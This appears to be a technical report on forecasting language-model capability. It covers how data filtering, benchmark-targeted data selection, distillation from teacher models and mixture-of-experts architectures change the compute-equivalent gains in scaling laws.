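In language modelling, effective data falls almost exactly in proportion to quality, so 10 billion tokens of quality 0.5 are worth about 5 billion clean tokens. The exponent that determines how fast effective data falls is γ/β, rather than γ. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from γ being below 1 that effective data falls more slowly than quality, which is true for translation but not for language modelling.

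If this law were right in general, better data would shift the curve by a constant factor. If better data doubled the effective tokens, for example, a developer could train the same model to the same loss with half the real tokens and half the compute at any scale. The harm from bad data would also shrink as datasets grew. For language modelling, lowering Q from 1 to 0.5 adds about 0.13 to the predicted loss at 1 billion tokens and about 0.05 at 10 billion.

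However, "quality" in these experiments means the absence of injected noise. The team assigned Q = 1 to ordinary web text and translated sentences, then damaged a chosen share of the examples. They replaced half the tokens in each damaged example with random tokens for language modelling, or with padding for translation. The language modelling result therefore suggests that a model learns almost nothing from a document with half its tokens randomised. A damaged translation pair was still worth about a quarter of a clean one, perhaps because the remaining tokens still showed how the two languages correspond.

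Unlike random damage, real filters change which subjects and styles a model sees, and so how closely the training text matches the test text. The experiments also used only one model size for each task, so they could not show how noise affects the size penalty. The simple law may well describe random damage correctly and still fail for the choices that Ardalani and colleagues studied.

A different experiment supports this distinction. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on better data also do better on worse data, as one would expect if quality were a single scale. This was mostly true when they lowered quality by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but not when they ranked web pages with a quality classifier. Pages of average rank often made better training data than the highest-ranked pages, even for predicting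 the highest-ranked pages themselves.

### Choosing text that resembles the test

A developer can also skip general notions of quality and select text for particular tasks. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, call their version of this benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. It works in three steps:

1. An embedding model turns benchmark training questions and 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers.
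2. Each document gets a score based on its best rank among the documents closest to any one benchmark question.
3. A simple classifier learns to recognise the top 10% of these documents, and the developer uses it to rank the whole collection.

The team trained more than 500 models, 53 for each dataset, with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. It predicted scores on ten benchmarks, using the loss on each as an intermediate step. Unless stated otherwise, each method kept the top 10% of tokens.

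On these benchmarks, DCLM-Baseline, a strong public filter, needed 2.1 times as much compute as BETR, and unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much. The 2.1× combines 1.8× on one collection of web text and 2.5× on another. The gain over unfiltered text varied widely by task: 10.4× on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, 5.2× on MMLU, and 1.8× on Winogrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is in particular documents, and less when a skill develops from language in general. A single compute-equivalent gain for "better data" therefore depends on which tasks are averaged.

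### How strict a filter should be

Mizrahi and colleagues then varied how much text they kept. With little compute, a small, closely matched set of documents worked best, but larger runs did better with looser filters. The best percentage to keep followed this formula, where C is training compute in FLOP:

F = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

By this formula, the best filter keeps the top 4% of the data at 10^20 FLOP and the top 22% at 10^23. The team tested only four levels (3%, 10%, 30% and no filtering), so it reports this as a shift from the top 3% to the top 30%. The shift from 3% to 10% occurs roughly within the range of the experiments, between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, while the top 30% at 10^23 is a prediction. If the formula continued to hold, the best filter at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP would keep everything, but the team warns that a different formula may fit better at such scales. The change was much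 more gradual when the team kept the model size fixed and only added training tokens.

If this trend is real, the gain from any fixed filter depends on scale. A developer who tests a strict filter on small models will measure a large gain, and much of it may disappear in the full run.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) go further in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, concluding that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on the full sample and on each filtered version, making many passes over the data. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss, even though only 28% of it passed the filter for English and all the test text was in English.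 The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, still did better with four of the five filters.

Even deliberate junk did little harm to the larger models. The team added documents with their words shuffled, and a 330-million-parameter model trained for long enough did better with most of these mixtures than without the shuffled documents. Such documents still show which words occur together. Mohri and colleagues suspect that a large model can process junk separately from useful text, while a small model doesn't have the capacity. They illustrate this with a simple linear model, which learns several unrelated tasks perfectly if it has enough internal dimensions and otherwise does worse on some of them. If so, filtering would mainly reduce the loss law's size penalty, and the benefit would fade as models grow.

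False statements are probably more harmful than noise, since a model trained on repeated claims that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that error. In a small check of web pages on four MMLU subjects, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least ten to one.

Part of the result arises because the filtered text runs out sooner. RefinedWeb, one of the stricter filters, keeps 13% of the sample, so a model trained on the filtered text reads it almost eight times in the number of tokens needed to read the unfiltered text once. The unfiltered text also needs more passes to overtake RefinedWeb as the collection grows. With a 1-billion-parameter model, this took about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion.

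Mohri and colleagues project from such crossing points that, for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10^30 FLOP. That is some 2,000 times the compute of the frontier pretraining run they cite, and the collection is 24,000 times larger than any they tested. A small random sample also has far fewer duplicates than the full archive. The team doesn't expect duplicates to change its general conclusion, but the results of Ardalani and colleagues make that less certain. The study gives developers no reason to stop filtering at current levels of compute.

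In a study first released in October 2025, Nait Saada and colleagues also looked for the best threshold, but found no clear trend after accounting for noise in the scores. They suspect that Mizrahi and colleagues found one because they extrapolated. But the largest training run that Nait Saada and colleagues describe, 1.3 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens, used about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. Below 10^21 FLOP, Mizrahi and colleagues also found the strictest filter best throughout, so the two studies hardly overlap in the range where the trend appears. The studies also selected text differently. Nait Saada and colleagues used classifiers that separate a small trusted collection from ordinary web pages, which is the more common method in practice.

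Larger runs probably favour looser filters. The large-scale trend in BETR and the repeated-data experiments both support this, and there is a plausible mechanism. How fast the best threshold changes with run size is much less certain.

### When good text runs out

Stricter filters leave less text, so developers may have to train on it more than once. The top 10% of one collection that Mizrahi and colleagues used comes to only 630 billion tokens, while developers commonly train models on more than 15 trillion. Their formula for the best filter assumes an unlimited supply of text, so the filters it gives are probably too strict for training runs of that size.

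Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *InfoLaw* how repeating training data breaks an ordinary compute curve. They sorted web text into six quality bands and trained models on different mixtures. In one mixture, 80% of the training tokens came from the top 5% of the text, which meant repeating that band 16 times. A curve fitted to models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters described those models well but predicted too low a loss for larger ones.

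Their alternative replaces compute with an estimate of the information the model has gained. Each band d contributes:

f_d × M_d × log K × (1 − e^(−λR_d/log K))

Here f_d is the information per token in the band, M_d is the number of different tokens taken from it, K is the total number of training tokens, and R_d is the number of times the band repeats. The rate λ depends on model size. The last factor approaches 1 as R_d grows, so each repetition adds less than the one before. Loss then follows a power law in the total information.

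Liu and colleagues fitted this law to 27 runs. For new mixtures, and for models of up to 7 billion parameters trained on 425 billion tokens, its error averaged 0.15% and never exceeded 0.96%. They also used it to choose a mixture for a 2.5-billion-parameter model. That mixture took half of its tokens from the top 5% of the data by quality and nearly all the rest from the next 15%, and it beat four standard mixtures. So forecasters can predict the effect of some data changes if the law includes the right inputs. But all the mixtures in this study used one collection and one quality score. A new kind of data would need a new value of f_d, which only experiments could supply.

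### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on data that resembles a benchmark's questions "training on the test task". It raises the score without more compute. It differs from contamination, where the test questions themselves end up in the training data. A developer who adds biology practice exams, or picks web pages that resemble them, trains on the test task even if this data contains no test questions.

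BETR openly uses benchmark questions to select training text, and the team found that leaked answers did not explain the gains. The average score was 62.3% when the team selected text with the benchmarks' training questions and 62.4% when it used the test questions. Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions changed the score by only 0.2 points.

Even without leaks, the choice of training data can have a very large effect on scores. The team trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models with the same architecture on 140 billion tokens each, and selected the text for a different benchmark each time. All the models used the same compute, but their MMLU scores ranged from 26%, about what guessing would give, to 53% for the model whose text was selected for MMLU. A curve from compute to MMLU score could pass through any of these points, depending on the data.

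How much of such a gain is real depends on what the score is meant to measure. A developer who wants a model that answers science questions gets a better one. But forecasters usually treat a benchmark as a sign of broader ability, so only the part of the gain that carries over to other tasks is useful to them.

Mizrahi and colleagues selected training text for 39 benchmarks and tested the results on ten others. With 140 billion training tokens, the average score on the ten rose from 56.0% without filtering to 60.9%. Selecting text for the ten benchmarks themselves gave about 62.3%, so more than three-quarters of that improvement was possible without targeting them. Variety in the target benchmarks seems to matter, since selecting for up to five brought no steady improvement on the ten tests, but adding more after that did.

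With ten times as many training tokens, the cost of a narrow target was also visible:

| Text selected for | Average on the ten benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| The ten benchmarks | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| The 39 others | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| General quality (DCLM-Baseline) | 64.8% | 46.3% |

The first model is the best of the three on the ten benchmarks but the worst on the other 39. The ten include tests of knowledge, common sense and language, so using varied benchmarks does not by itself prevent this problem. General filters are also affected, because their designers usually keep the versions that raise benchmark scores. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter classifier-based filters generally improved ARC-Easy scores, even when they made models worse at predicting the trusted text that was meant to define quality.

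Besides testing on tasks that nobody selected for, researchers can give an older model the same practice as a new one before comparing them. If brief training on similar questions closes the gap, the older model already had most of the ability, and the new recipe mainly taught the format or the subject. If a gap remains, it is better evidence of a general improvement. The result is harder to interpret for tests of knowledge, because practice questions can teach the facts themselves.

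Post-training gives many models this kind of practice anyway, so it could erase some of the advantage from targeted pretraining data. Mizrahi and colleagues did not test whether their gains last through post-training. Their 2.1× therefore describes models before that stage, while most published benchmark scores come from post-trained models.

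## Distillation from stronger models

Distillation trains one model, the student, on new material generated by a stronger model, the teacher, whereas most other methods for improving data select from existing text. The student often outperforms an ordinary model trained with the same compute, partly because the usual count leaves out the compute used for the teacher. Forecasters have to decide whether to include that compute, and often they don't know that a teacher was used.

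### Learning from probabilities and from written answers

In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities:

1. Both models read the same training text. At each position, each model gives a probability to every possible next token.
2. The training program calculates the student's loss as −Σ p(a) log q(a), where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary.
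3. The optimizer adjusts the student's parameters to lower this loss, which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula, but with a probability of 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. In ordinary training on the sentence "She poured the tea into a mug", the student learns only that "mug" came next. A teacher might give 50% to "cup", 30% to "mug" and 5% to "flask". Without the teacher, the student could learn these probabilities only from many similar sentences. Researchers don't agree on exactly why distillation works, but this extra information per token is a common explanation.

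A developer without access to the probabilities can use the teacher's written answers, which any paying customer can get. The developer sends the teacher many questions, discards answers that are wrong or badly written, and trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token. Written answers carry less information per token than full probabilities, but they can include long worked solutions, which are rare on the web. If the teacher learned reasoning through compute-intensive reinforcement learning, the student can imitate the successful reasoning without repeating the search.

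On-policy distillation combines the two methods. The student generates its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities for each token show where to correct them, so the student is trained on the mistakes it makes.

### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teachers' output probabilities. The paper's law predicts a student's loss L_S from its parameter count N_S, the number of tokens D_S it trains on, and the teacher's loss L_T. The teacher's size and training data affect the prediction only through L_T.

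L_S = L_T + M × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

M = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L₀ is the loss the student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the remaining letters are positive constants. As in the Chinchilla law, the penalties in the brackets shrink as the student grows or trains on more text. M describes how hard the teacher is to imitate.

A better teacher has a lower L_T, which helps the student, but also a higher M, which hurts it. The benefit is larger at first, but beyond a certain point the increase in M outweighs it, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. In the experiments, the student's probabilities differed more from the teacher's as the teacher improved. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap is in general learning ability, so training the teacher for longer can cause it,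 as can making the teacher larger.

The law matched the measured losses to within about 1%, even when extrapolated from weaker models to stronger ones. But its form can't be exactly right. Because M and the penalties are positive, it always predicts that a student will do worse than its teacher, and some students in the experiments did better.

Smaller studies also find limits to the value of a strong teacher. In *Switch-KD* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, replacing a 3-billion-parameter teacher with a 7-billion-parameter one raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter student from 64.8 to 65.3, but lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter student's score from 60.1 to 59.8. *KDFP* (2026) also reports that larger teachers mostly didn't help. For written reasoning, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) advises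 developers to check first that distillation improves the student at all and, if it does and the available teachers differ a lot, to choose the stronger one.

To find out when distillation is worth its cost, Busbridge and colleagues added up three kinds of compute. With the usual approximations, and with N_T and D_T for the teacher's parameters and training tokens, these are:

- training the student: 6N_S D_S
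- running the teacher over the student's text: 2N_T D_S
- training the teacher: 6N_T D_T

If the teacher's compute is not counted, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. With enough compute, ordinary training matches distillation from even the best teacher. If the developer must train a teacher and will use it for only one student, ordinary training is better at every budget. Distillation can therefore save compute only when the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as training more students or serving customers.

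These results describe loss in pretraining on web text, and benchmark scores can behave differently. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), one weak teacher made a student 0.3% worse at predicting text like its training data, but 1.6% better on other text and 0.7% better on benchmark tasks. Distillation can thus shift the curve relating compute to benchmark scores while barely moving the curve relating compute to loss.

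### Distilling a reasoning model

The best-known comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained several smaller models on 800,000 samples produced with its reasoning model R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. It also ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model, using mathematics, programming and science problems. The scores below are percentages. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

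| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32-billion student, distillation only | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32-billion model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

Training the student took very little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the samples at about 4 billion tokens and R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. One pass over 4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, about a five-thousandth of R1's total. Epoch AI says the student learned from R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek reports training it on written samples. DeepSeek cautions that surpassing human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

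The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares the results and computing time of reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. Both started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from stronger models' written answers and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

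The team also gave each model 64 attempts per problem. The share of AIME problems solved at least once stayed at 90.0% after reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3% after distillation. The team takes this as a sign that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, but the difference is one problem on a 30-problem exam.

The tenfold saving applies to a developer who already has the teacher, since the 1,800 hours can hardly include training a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. The comparison also covers only mathematics and programming. Distillation outperformed reinforcement learning in a smaller experiment too, reported in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026). After 150 updates, distillation had raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 10% to over 41% on AIME 2024, while reinforcement learning had reached about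 25%. Reinforcement learning reached 35% after 240 updates.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Suppose a developer trains a student with 10^23 FLOP, using a teacher that took 3 × 10^25. Suppose also that the student does as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Its position on the compute axis, and even whether distillation seems to save compute, depends on how the forecaster counts the teacher:

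| Teacher's training cost | Compute counted (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 1 × 10^23 | 5× |
| Included in full | 3.01 × 10^25 | 0.017× |
| Shared among 10 students | 3.1 × 10^24 | 0.16× |
| Shared among 100 students | 4 × 10^23 | 1.25× |

A compute figure that excludes the teacher works for forecasting how soon other developers will reproduce an existing capability, as long as they can use the teacher. It is the relevant figure for estimating how quickly a dangerous capability might spread.

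Total compute, including the teacher's, is the right measure for forecasting when someone will first reach a new capability, because no stronger model exists to distill from. It is also the right measure for a developer without access to stronger models. If the teacher was distilled from earlier models, the total should include their compute too.

Splitting the teacher's cost among its students makes sense when a developer is budgeting for a whole family of models. In this example, distillation breaks even at 75 students, or fewer if the teacher also earns money as a product. Legal compute thresholds have their own counting rules.

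The table leaves out the compute used to run the teacher, which can be large. If both models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the student would have about 29 billion parameters and the teacher 500 billion. Calculating the teacher's probabilities for all 580 billion of the student's training tokens would take about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost six times the student's own training compute. That would more than cancel the fivefold gain, unless the developer stored the probabilities and reused them. Having the teacher write 4 billion tokens of answers would take only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Leaving out the teacher's compute is therefore reasonable when the student trains on written answers, but often not when it trains on the teacher's probabilities.

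### The falling cost of catching up

MIRI estimated how quickly the compute needed to catch up falls, excluding teacher models' compute. It took scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks and fitted a separate line to the falling compute needed for each score. The median of these lines falls by 16× a year, and their weighted average by about 60×. The average depends heavily on the line for a score of 45, where six models imply a fall of 30,000× a year. Without that line, the average would be about 25×.

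One critic of the estimate argued that it depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people think used compute inefficiently. MIRI recalculated without them and got 44× and 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections still apply. Developers may have tuned newer models more closely to benchmarks, and training compute doesn't include the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer. The critic still agreed that the training compute needed to catch up falls by much more than 3× a year. For the year to September 2026, MIRI's central forecast was a 20-fold fall and the critic's was about 13-fold.

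Distillation probably explains part of this. Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses that it lets developers approach a stronger model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but doubts that the reduction reaches tenfold. The evidence is limited. Models distilled from R1 appear to need orders of magnitude less pretraining compute than ordinary models on MATH, but only several times less on GPQA. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with six times fewer training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5 mini does much worse on some benchmarks.

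A one-off efficiency gain can't sustain a fast yearly rate for long. If distillation made models five times as efficient at some point in MIRI's two-year period, it would contribute about 2.2× a year. Removing it would reduce a rate of 60× a year to about 27×, and a rate of 16× to about 7×. Distillation could contribute more if developers also kept getting better at it.

MIRI's check of its own result shows how hard it is to separate the effect of distillation from other causes. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with about a tenth of the compute. The Qwen team trained it and five other models by distillation. If its teacher was Qwen3-32B, one of the two teachers the team names, the 6ND estimate puts the teacher's pretraining at about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the student's. Counting all of the teacher's pretraining would cancel the compute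 saving, while dividing it among the six students would leave a saving of about fourfold. However, MIRI found that the two models were already about equally capable before post-training. Better data and architecture may therefore explain most of the tenfold saving, with distillation providing the extra performance.

Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate of 6× a year excludes models known to be distilled, and including them changes it little. This suggests that distillation isn't the whole explanation, but only if the developers of the remaining models didn't use it.

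### Performance outside the usual benchmarks

Catch-up rates mean less if students match their teachers only on popular tests. Scores in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* suggest this may be true of R1's 32-billion-parameter student. It scored 94.3% on MATH-500, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 31.3% on Multi-IF, a test of following instructions in several languages, where R1 scored 67.7%. The gap between them also grew from about 7 points on the 2024 edition of AIME (79.8% for R1 and 72.6% for the student) to about 20 on the 2025 edition (70.0% and 49.6%).

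Distillation doesn't always have this effect. Qwen3-14B, which also learned from a teacher, fell only from 79.3% to 70.4% between the two exams, though its developers released it after the 2025 exam. The range of the training data seems to matter a lot. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student got worse on other tests after learning from a stronger teacher using only simple arithmetic word problems. With 10% of the training data drawn from a broader reasoning dataset, the student improved on all five benchmarks and matched its teacher on AIME when both had eight attempts per problem.

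*Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested another 8-billion-parameter student on 44 tasks unlike its training data. The teacher solved 20 of them, and the student solved 9 in one run and 11 in another. The student had learned from very few examples, so the result provides little evidence about large-scale distillation. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that matching a teacher on one measure doesn't show that the student has kept the underlying ability, and that developers should report what their students lose.

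Comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones provides indirect evidence, because some open-weight developers are thought to rely on distillation. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle, 2026) compares the two groups on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on. Some of the private tests weren't fully private, and outside companies that host open models may run them badly. The larger gap on private tests may also come from developers tuning their models to public benchmarks without distillation.

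A student model can outperform its teacher in some areas, probably because its developer also trains it in other ways. According to *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, GLM 5.1, an open model whose developer allegedly trained it on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus on a private test of finding and exploiting security flaws.

### Undisclosed teachers

Forecasters can correct for distillation only if they know about it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that the exchanges attributed to MiniMax could amount to 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese research on ways to hide evidence of distillation.

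Undisclosed distillation adds bias as well as noise to the data, because some kinds of model are more likely to have had a teacher. Suppose a capability score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and a forecaster has data on models from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. If only the smallest models had undisclosed teachers, and the benefit was equivalent to five times as much compute, they would score about 7 points higher than models trained with the same compute but no teacher. A line from the smallest models to the largest would then rise by only 6.5 points per tenfold increase. Extended to 10^27 FLOP, it would predict a score about 7 points too low for a model without a teacher.

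Hidden distillation can also make forecasts too high. If it becomes more common over time, a fit that includes release dates will count the resulting gains as general software progress, and so overpredict performance for the most advanced developers, who have no stronger model to learn from. Removing the models known to be distilled doesn't solve this, because those with undisclosed distillation remain in the data. Forecasters can at least refit the curve under different assumptions about which models were distilled and check how much their predictions change.

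## Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture of experts makes it hard to say how large a model is, just as distillation makes it hard to say how much compute went into it. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so one number, N, describes both how much it can store and how much work it does per token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and its total parameter count can be 20 times the number it uses. A forecaster applying a law fitted to dense models must choose one of these counts as N, and neither gives the right answer.

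### How routing works

In a Transformer, attention layers combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. The feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters and do most of the computation. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some or all of them with groups of parallel networks, called experts. Each group handles a token in three steps:

1. A router, which is a very small network, gives every expert a score for the token.
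2. The experts with the highest scores process the token, for example 8 out of 288. The others do nothing.
3. The model adds up the chosen experts' outputs, usually giving more weight to those with higher scores.

Developers train the router and the experts together. They usually add a penalty for uneven routing, because the router may otherwise send most tokens to a few experts. Many recent models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

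The total parameters include every expert. The active parameters are those used to process a single token: the attention layers, the chosen experts and any shared experts. Adding experts raises the total but hardly changes the computation per token.

### DeepSeek-V3 by both counts

DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND estimate gives two very different results:

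- with active parameters: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- with total parameters: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The lower figure is correct because idle experts do no computation. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found that the active-parameter estimate closely matched a detailed count of operations, however many experts were idle. Like 6ND for dense models, the estimate is too low for long texts, though the gap narrows as models grow. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, trained small models on texts of 8,192 tokens, where the exact count was 7 to 17 operations per active parameter per token instead of 6.

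Neither the active nor the total parameter count works for predicting loss. The published Chinchilla law predicts a loss of about 1.88 for DeepSeek-V3 with its 37 billion active parameters, and 1.81 with all 671 billion. By the same law, closing that gap by training with more compute would take about 16 times as much compute. The right value is probably in between. The extra experts should make the model better than a dense one with 37 billion parameters, but a dense model that used all 671 billion for every token would probably be better still. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, which performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion.

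Researchers who fit scaling laws to mixture-of-experts models also disagree on whether N means active or total parameters. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes the N in another team's law as active parameters, although that team defined it as the total. In a model like DeepSeek-V3, where the two counts differ 18-fold, confusing them would make a prediction badly wrong.

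### Does the advantage shrink or grow with scale?

The first large study of how these models scale was Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. The team trained 168 models, including dense ones for comparison, with three routing methods and up to 512 experts per layer. Leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their law is:

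log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

Here N is the number of active parameters and E is the number of experts. The benefit of more experts depends on b + c log N. For the best routing method, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009, so the benefit shrinks as the model grows. Ten times as many experts lowers the loss by about 6% for a model with 1 billion active parameters, but only 2% for one with 100 billion. The benefit disappears at 937 billion active parameters for this method and at about 85 billion for the other two routing methods.

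Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. Their law predicts that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that the saving exceeds 40× beyond 10^25 FLOP.

The main difference was training length. Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. A model with 15 million active parameters got almost 9,000 tokens per parameter, while one at the predicted cutoff of 937 billion would get about 0.14. Krajewski and colleagues varied the training length from 16 to 130 billion tokens and then calculated the best length for each budget. They argue that a fixed number of tokens leaves large models badly undertrained, both dense and mixture-of-experts, and that this hurts mixture-of-experts models more. This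 is plausible, since each expert learns from only a fraction of the tokens. Clark and colleagues had warned that the cutoff depended heavily on training length and would probably rise with more tokens, but thought their general analysis would hold.

Krajewski and colleagues also varied the size of the experts, which Clark and colleagues had kept equal to that of an ordinary feed-forward layer. Krajewski's group defined granularity, G, as the number of small experts that replace one full-sized expert. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) illustrates why smaller experts can help. Suppose a model must handle three topics in three languages. If each token goes to one expert, the model needs nine experts, one for each combination of topic and language, but if each token goes to two smaller experts, it needs only six, three for topics and three for languages.

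The resulting law adds granularity to the Chinchilla formula, with N as the total number of parameters:

L = (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β + c

With the fitted constants, raising G from 1 to 16 lowers the size penalty by about 8%, roughly as much as doubling the total parameters would.

The same constants only weakly support the explanation based on training length. The data penalty is 30.8/D^0.147 for mixture-of-experts models and 26.7/D^0.127 for dense ones, so it falls faster for mixture-of-experts models, as the explanation requires. But the mixture-of-experts penalty is already the lower of the two beyond roughly a thousand tokens. At 130 billion tokens the law therefore puts mixture-of-experts models ahead at every size and doesn't reproduce the cutoff Clark and colleagues predicted. Fixed training length is still the most likely reason for the disagreement, but nobody has isolated its effect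 by repeating the 2022 experiments with longer training. The cutoff was also an extrapolation, since the largest model in that study had 200 billion total parameters.

### A law with sparsity as a variable

Abnar and colleagues describe a mixture-of-experts model by its sparsity, S, which is the share of experts that stay idle for each token. A dense model has S = 0, and a model that uses 8 of 288 experts has S ≈ 0.97. Their law is:

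L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

The first two terms and the last come from the Chinchilla law, with N as total parameters. The third term depends only on sparsity. Its fitted exponent λ is negative, so the term shrinks as more experts stay idle. The fourth lets the effect of sparsity depend on model size. The team left all runs with 98% sparsity out of the fit and used them to test it.

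Sparser models reached a lower loss at every compute budget tested, from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. The best sparse models had more total parameters than dense ones but fewer active parameters, so they could train on more tokens with the same compute. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted the same formula to new runs, with a slightly different definition of sparsity, and found the same pattern at five budgets.

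This result assumes that memory is not a constraint. If the total number of parameters is fixed, too much sparsity leaves too few active parameters, so an intermediate level of sparsity works best. For models with up to about 500 million total parameters, though, a dense model was best at most budgets. Idle experts also take up memory, and sending tokens to experts on different chips takes time, so savings in FLOP overstate savings in money.

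To find the best overall design, Wan and colleagues trained more than 670 mixture-of-experts models with 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP each. Every model used 8 of 288 experts per token, but the split of computation between the experts and the rest of the model varied. The loss was lowest when total parameters were about 18 to 25 times active parameters, and it hardly changed within that range. DeepSeek-V3, with a ratio of 18, is at the low end. The flat minimum helps forecasters, because moderate differences in design should not move a model far off the curve. The study compares these models only with one another, so it doesn't measure their gain over dense models.

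### How much compute does it save?

Tian and colleagues measured the gain directly. Their "efficiency leverage" is the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model at the same loss. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, and worked out suitable learning rates and batch sizes for dense and mixture-of-experts models separately. Their fitted law is:

gain = Â^(1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀ C − 0.117 log₂ G + 0.0167 (log₂ G)²)

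Â is approximately the share of active experts plus 0.016. G is again granularity, but defined so that its value is half what Krajewski and colleagues' definition gives. The paper doesn't state the bases of the logarithms, but using base 10 for compute and base 2 for granularity reproduces its main predictions. Because Â is below 1 for sparse models, a more negative exponent means a larger gain.

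For two designs, the law gives:

| Design | 10^20 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of experts active, G = 2 | 1.7× | 2.1× | 2.5× |
| 3.1% of experts active, G = 12 | 4.6× | 7.2× | 11.5× |

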